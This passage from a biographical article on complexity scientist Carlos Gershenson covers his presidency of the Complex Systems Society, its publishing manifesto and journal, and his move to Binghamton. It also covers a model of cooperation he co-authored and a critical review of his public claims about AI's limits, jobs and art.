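While at UNAM, Gershenson co-chaired two international conferences in Cancún. The first was the 2016 Artificial Life conference, whose proceedings he edited with five colleagues, including Hiroki Sayama of Binghamton University. The second was the 2017 Conference on Complex Systems, which he chaired with José Luis Mateos, a UNAM physicist.

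The 2017 conference was the first in the series to take place in Latin America. According to the Complex Systems Society's *Annual Conference on Complex Systems (ECCS or CCS)*, the series was European until 2014 and held its first "global" edition in the United States in 2015. It reached Asia in 2019, in Singapore, and returned to Latin America in 2023, in Salvador, Brazil. The Society tries to alternate between Europe, Asia and the Americas, but depends on offers to host. In a call for 2025 hosts, which Complexity Digest carried ahead of the April 2024 deadline, the Society said it would prefer bids from outside Europe, but the conference went to Siena, Italy, a year after it was held in Exeter in the United Kingdom.

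### The Complex Systems Society

According to its *About* page, the Complex Systems Society began as a European organization in Turin in December 2004 and became international in Oxford in 2006. It promotes research, advises on teaching, represents the field internationally and runs the annual conference. Its local chapters do similar work on a smaller scale. The Society's branch for young researchers, yrCSS, offers scholarships and collaboration grants and holds a warm-up event before each conference.

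Under the Complex Systems Society's *Society Governance*, members elect a president for three years. The Society also has a council of 57 people and an executive committee of 12, and a third of each changes every year. Gershenson was on the council by the time of his 2015–2016 sabbatical and became vice-president secretary in 2021. Under the by-laws, the vice-president secretary keeps the membership list and arranges for members to see what information the Society has about them. Gershenson succeeded José Fernando Mendes as president in 2024.

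### A manifesto and a free journal

The Society's most ambitious project under Gershenson is about academic publishing. In February 2025 the Complex Systems Society (2025) published a manifesto against judging research by the impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited. It argued that researchers have to publish in expensive, prestigious journals to advance their careers, that high fees keep many people in poorer countries from publishing at all, and that the growing number of journals and submissions has overwhelmed peer review. The Society promised to disregard impact factors in its own awards and reviews, and to support journals that are free to use.

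Gershenson had criticized the impact factor on his blog in 2009, partly because it covered only about a tenth of published work. He wanted Google Scholar to offer an alternative measure based on its much larger database. The manifesto goes further, since a broader citation count would still use a number as a proxy for quality.

The Society then started its own journal, *Transactions of the Complex Systems Society* (TOCSS), which a task force had been working on since October 2024. According to TOCSS's *About*, the journal began in 2026 and is published only online. It covers complex systems in any field and charges neither authors nor readers, according to TOCSS's *About the Journal*. TOCSS's *Inaugural issue coming soon!* (2026), a notice from July, announced that a first issue with articles by prominent members of the field was planned before the end of the year. Other researchers could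 submit papers shortly afterwards. The journal addresses the manifesto's complaint about fees, but it also adds another journal to a system already short of reviewers.

The Society and its president still depend on commercial publishers. Gershenson's review appeared in *npj Complexity*, a Springer Nature journal, about a month after the manifesto. That September, Complexity Digest's *CfP Special collection* invited papers for a collection in the same journal, inspired by the Society's 2025 conference. At the Society's 2026 conference, Wiley's journal *Complexity* sponsored the prize for best reviewer. None of this breaks the manifesto's promises, which did not include a boycott.

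### Public positions and the 2026 conference

The council of the Complex Systems Society has also approved an open letter on academic freedom and human rights. The Society's notice gives the date as 2 December, without a year. Separately, some members circulated a letter asking the Society to publicly recognize what they called the ongoing genocide in Gaza. More than 100 people signed it, including members, conference participants and other complexity researchers. This request does not establish the Society's position or Gershenson's.

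The 2026 conference took place from 9 to 16 October at Binghamton University, where Gershenson now works. The Complex Systems Society's *CCS 2026* lists Sayama and Luis Rocha, both Binghamton professors, as general chairs. Gershenson was not on the organizing committee. Complexity Digest's *Call for Abstracts* (2026) invited work on subjects from network structure to machine learning and required a one-page abstract with a figure. The program included a panel on the practical and ethical sides of using AI in complex systems research.

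The Society has also written a guide for future organizers, covering the process from the first bid to the final report. According to the Complex Systems Society's *Events*, the next conference will be in Wrocław, Poland, in September 2027, the year Gershenson's term ends. The 2028 conference will be in Changsha, China, the second in the series held in Asia.

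## The move to Binghamton and his public statements on AI

Gershenson moved to Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), in the fall of 2023. SUNY's Empire Innovation Program, which helps campuses recruit and keep researchers with strong records, funded the post. According to Binghamton University's *Gershenson to join Watson College faculty as SUNY EIP professor*, the engineering school, Watson College, wanted to hire three professors who would use AI to improve health care, and Gershenson was the first.

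### The appointment

Gershenson learned of the opening from members of the Department of Systems Science and Industrial Engineering who had read his papers, met him at conferences or worked with him. Hiroki Sayama was probably one of them, since he said he was glad "to be able to bring Carlos to Binghamton". The two had edited conference proceedings together and contributed to *Complexity Explained*, a 2019 introduction to the basic concepts of complexity science. Luis Rocha said that few complexity researchers had Gershenson's training in systems science, and that he looked forward to working with him. Rocha had co-edited the proceedings in which Gershenson and Kauffman published their 2006 study of redundancy.

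Gershenson told the student newspaper Pipe Dream that his work on AI had started with automating medical triage in Mexico City, and that he had taken part in a study of the H1N1 pandemic with American and Mexican health agencies. He was also interested in how habits spread. Friends who meet every week for tamales and atole, for example, may all gain weight together, even though obesity isn't infectious. He wanted to model such effects with real data and find ways to spread healthier habits, and he hoped to work with the university's pharmacy school.

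Gershenson now describes himself as a tenured full professor. He also kept a connection with UNAM, and his 2024 papers list IIMAS and C3 alongside Binghamton. The connection was evidently looser than his old post, because his web page dates the end of his UNAM professorship to 2023 and a later preprint lists Binghamton as his only affiliation.

### A review and a model of cooperation

The first of Gershenson's two main papers from 2025, neither of which is about health care, is the review of self-organizing systems in *npj Complexity*. It repeats his view that self-organization is a way of describing systems, and he adds an example of when that description is useful. People's interactions produce a society's norms, which then constrain people, so it helps to describe both the individuals and the society. The society's average height can be calculated from individual heights alone, and calling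 the society self-organizing adds nothing to our understanding of that average.

The review is less convincing on policy. In the metro trial, Gershenson's team could not change the passengers but could change how they interacted, and he suggests the same approach for teachers, politicians and businesspeople. But passengers lose almost nothing by waiting beside the door, while a corrupt politician loses a lot from rules that work. He is cautious about AI and leaves open whether it helps to describe large language models as self-organizing.

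Gershenson wrote the second paper, the preprint *Life Finds a Way* (2025), with Kauffman and first author Sean Maley, of Binghamton and Finger Lakes Community College. It models how communities of mutual support can form among members that often harm one another. Its main example is soil bacteria, and biologists disagree about how often the bacteria help each other. One survey found that most pairs harm each other on balance. A later screen of 180,408 interactions found that help was common, but the share of pairs with at least one helpful interaction ranged from about a fifth to well over half, depending on the carbon source. The team therefore varied the model's main setting, ρ, the probability that an attempted interaction is harmful, across its range.

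Each time step works as follows:

1. One new member joins, with four random traits between 0 and 1: its capacity to help, its openness to help, its capacity to harm and its vulnerability to harm.
2. The program pairs it with every existing member in both directions. For each direction it draws a random number of opportunities, k, and sets a tolerance P, which is k × p_max or 1, whichever is smaller. The setting p_max controls how easily members form links.
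3. It then makes up to six attempts in each direction. A helpful attempt succeeds if the giver's capacity to help and the receiver's openness to help differ by less than P. Harmful attempts work the same way with the other two traits.
4. All members age by one step. Those at least 100 steps old leave if they have no incoming links, or if more than half of what they have received from later arrivals is harm.

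Suppose p_max is 0.003 and there are two opportunities, so P is 0.006. A member with a capacity to help of 0.500 can then help one whose openness is 0.504, but not one whose openness is 0.510.

The team looked for strongly connected components, groups in which following the links can lead from any member to any other. At ρ = 0.3, nearly all members joined a single group within about 1,500 steps. At ρ = 0.5 this took longer, and the group had about 1,500 members by step 8,000. At ρ = 0.7 the population stopped growing, and the largest group varied between about a tenth and two thirds of the population. Growth over the last 500 steps of a run fell to zero at a ρ of about 0.6, or three harmful attempts for every two helpful ones.

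These groups are less cooperative than the word suggests, because harmful links also count as connections. Maley and colleagues explain that the cooperation comes from the rule for removing members. The model removes older members that have received more harm than help, so the older members that remain have received at least as much help as harm.

The rules also guarantee some of the survival at high levels of harm. One member joins at every step and none can leave for 100 steps, so the population can't stay below about 100 however hostile the setting. With ρ at 0.7 and the highest p_max reported for that value, the largest group had about 150 members and included almost everyone. About two thirds of them were therefore too new for the leaving rule to apply.

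The threshold of 0.6 is also uncertain. When ρ is above 0.5, a member that stays long enough is likely to receive more harm than help. Some of the growth between 0.5 and 0.6 may come from members that have so far, by chance, received more help than harm, so longer runs might lower the threshold. The preprint is inconsistent here, since in another passage the groups reach an upper limit once ρ is above 0.5.

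Maley and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: helpers lose nothing by helping, the model has no space or chemistry, and species affect each other only in pairs. In a real community of seven bacterial species, growing them in pairs was not enough to predict the outcome for the whole community, and researchers also had to use combinations of three. The model is most useful as a baseline for such studies because it shows that a community can hold together when most of its pairwise interactions are harmful, without any special effects among three or more species.

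### Early articles and a 2018 talk

Gershenson has written about AI for the public since he was a student. Gershenson García lists three relevant articles in *La Jornada*: one on technology and unemployment from November 1998, one on artificial and natural intelligence from June 1999, and a third from September 2003. The title of the third, "Porqué las Máquinas No Conquistarán al Mundo", means that machines will not conquer the world.

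An undated English essay on his homepage, *Why Computers Will Not Take Over the World*, has almost the same title as the third article and is probably a version of it. In it, Gershenson argued that asking whether computers are better than people makes no sense without saying at what. Computers are good at handling structured information, while people are better at surviving and adapting in an unpredictable world. He compared the question to asking whether a goose is better than a pig. He expected people and machines to merge gradually, and saw no more reason for computers to rebel than for an artificial limb to turn on its owner.

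This is a good reply to the science fiction he had in mind, in which superior machines decide that people are unnecessary. It is weaker against other dangers, because a machine could do great harm without being better than people at everything, or while pursuing a purpose that somebody gave it. Gershenson also thought that a machine would need at least as long as a person to learn by interacting with its environment. Today's language models instead learned much of what they can do from text, in far less time than a child takes to grow up.

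On 31 May 2018, Gershenson gave a talk on the past, present and future of AI at an art and science festival in Mexico City. His main argument, as Gamiño González (2018) reported in *El ser humano, ¿reemplazado por una máquina?*, was that designers build each AI system for one domain. A self-driving car can't ride a motorcycle, so replacing a person would take countless different machines. This was a fair description of AI in 2018, but it no longer holds, because one general-purpose model can now write software, draft a contract and work on a proof.

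He again said that people and machines complement each other, this time comparing them to fish and mammals, which generally coexist. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because humans are mammals and have overfished many fish populations.

He also warned that when people let algorithms on their phones decide for them, their decisions become less varied, even if each one seems better. Sayama later expressed a similar worry in Binghamton University's *The future of artificial intelligence*, saying that the output of AI tools is becoming more alike because everyone uses the same few. Gershenson also said that machines might one day demand rights if they became as important as people. He ended the talk optimistically, describing the relationship as a symbiosis.

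### The argument from formal limits

His most detailed statement on AI is *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, which he first posted as a preprint in 2024. Gershenson (2024) gives two reasons why faster computers alone will not produce machines that do everything people hoped for, one about prediction and the other about what formal systems can do.

The first argument is that interactions produce information that was absent from a system's starting conditions, so the only way to find out what a complex system will do is to run it or simulate every step. Researchers call this computational irreducibility. In a deterministic system, such as a random Boolean network with a fixed updating order, the starting state and the rules already determine the future, so it is more accurate to say that there is no shortcut for working it out. Irreducibility limits how well anyone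 can predict what an AI system will do, which matters for safety, but it doesn't limit what the system can do.

The second argument begins with Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Gershenson writes that Gödel proved that formal systems "could not be complete nor consistent". This is wrong as it stands, because many formal systems are consistent and some are also complete. Gödel's first theorem, in the slightly stronger form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to consistent systems that are strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Any such system can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its own language. It also cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

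Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. The best-known problem of this type is the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. One could then write a program D that takes any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own code, and does the opposite. D would stop on its own code if and only if it didn't stop, so H cannot exist.

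Gershenson connects these results with meaning. People can change what words and things mean to them as circumstances change, and he suggests that the formal systems underlying AI limit machines' ability to do the same. He called deep neural networks and large language models "just" statistical engines and doubted that the same approach would lead to an understanding of meaning.

The theorems don't support this step. They are about procedures, so concluding that only machines face a limit requires the further premise that human thought is not computable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas defended that premise in 1961 by arguing that people can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. But they can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and a computer can also prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true. Gershenson does not use Lucas's argument. In his early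 essay he allowed that brains might be computable in theory, and in the 2024 paper he notes that living things can't change the laws of physics and so have limits too.

Gödel's theorem also applies poorly to language models. A model's calculations follow fixed rules, but it does not derive its answers from consistent axioms. It can guess, contradict itself and correct itself, as people can. The theorem does not prevent it from using an old word in a new sense.

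In a footnote, Gershenson says that present methods will not reach the failed goals but new ones might, so he is not claiming the goals are impossible. This qualification makes the paper more reasonable but weakens its appeal to Gödel and Turing, because their theorems apply to every computable method, including any invented later. If a new kind of program could overcome the limit, the limit did not come from the theorems.

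The theorems also allow machines to do a lot of mathematics. In July 2025, a year after Gershenson revised the preprint, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Models have since contributed to research mathematics.

Proofs like these don't go beyond Gödel's limit, because mathematicians can write them out in a standard formal system. But they show that the limit was not what kept earlier machines from doing difficult mathematics. Gershenson may still be right about whether the models understand what they prove, but calling them statistical engines was a poor way to predict what they could do.

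### AI winters, jobs and art

Gershenson made more practical forecasts in an interview for Binghamton University's *Work in the age of artificial intelligence*. The article has no reliable date, but its reference to Google's advice "earlier this year" to put glue on pizza places it in 2024. The university reused some of his remarks in a later article, probably in 2025.

Gershenson said that people tend to think breakthroughs are closer than they are. When the results disappoint, funding stops and takes about a decade to recover, a period researchers call an AI winter. His examples were machine translation and early neural networks in the 1960s, and in the 1990s expert systems, which were programs meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions. He also thought the current boom was different because the largest companies now work with information, while in earlier booms they were banks or industrial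 firms. No new AI winter had begun by December 2026.

In his paper that year, he made a similar point about self-driving cars, which he said were still "two years away" after more than fifteen years. But driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

Gershenson thought it was premature to say that AI could do the work of secretaries or law clerks. He expected that computers would let fewer people do the same work in some cases, but that employers could very rarely take people "out of the loop" altogether. More often, he said, they would be unable to remove anyone.

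Some of the work at his university fits this forecast. Alexey Kolmogorov, a Binghamton physicist, told Binghamton University that neural networks had made his group's search for new materials a hundred times faster, letting it screen more than three million compounds in a year. The group still checks the networks' predictions. Doctors likewise still make the diagnosis when AI helps them look for cancer, according to a later Binghamton University article.

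On the other hand, models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A person still has to set each task and check the result, but that may take fewer people than doing the work.

So far Gershenson has been right that most work still needs people. His forecast is less helpful on how many people will have jobs, because an office that replaces four of its five clerks with a model and keeps one to check its writing still has a human in the loop. In the same Binghamton article, management professor Surinder Kahai addressed this more directly, saying that AI passes the knowledge of highly skilled workers on to less skilled ones, so companies may decide they need fewer highly skilled workers.

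Gershenson compared generative AI to photography, which took over capturing likenesses and left painters free to try other things, such as Cubism. He expected artists to explore what the technology can't yet do well and to make new kinds of work with computers. Painting survived photography, but many professional painters of miniature portraits lost their trade, so the comparison supports his confidence in art more than it should reassure illustrators.

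He has said little in public, in Spanish or English, about catastrophic risks from AI, apart from dismissing a machine takeover in the early essay. He does not seem to have taken a position on how governments should regulate AI.
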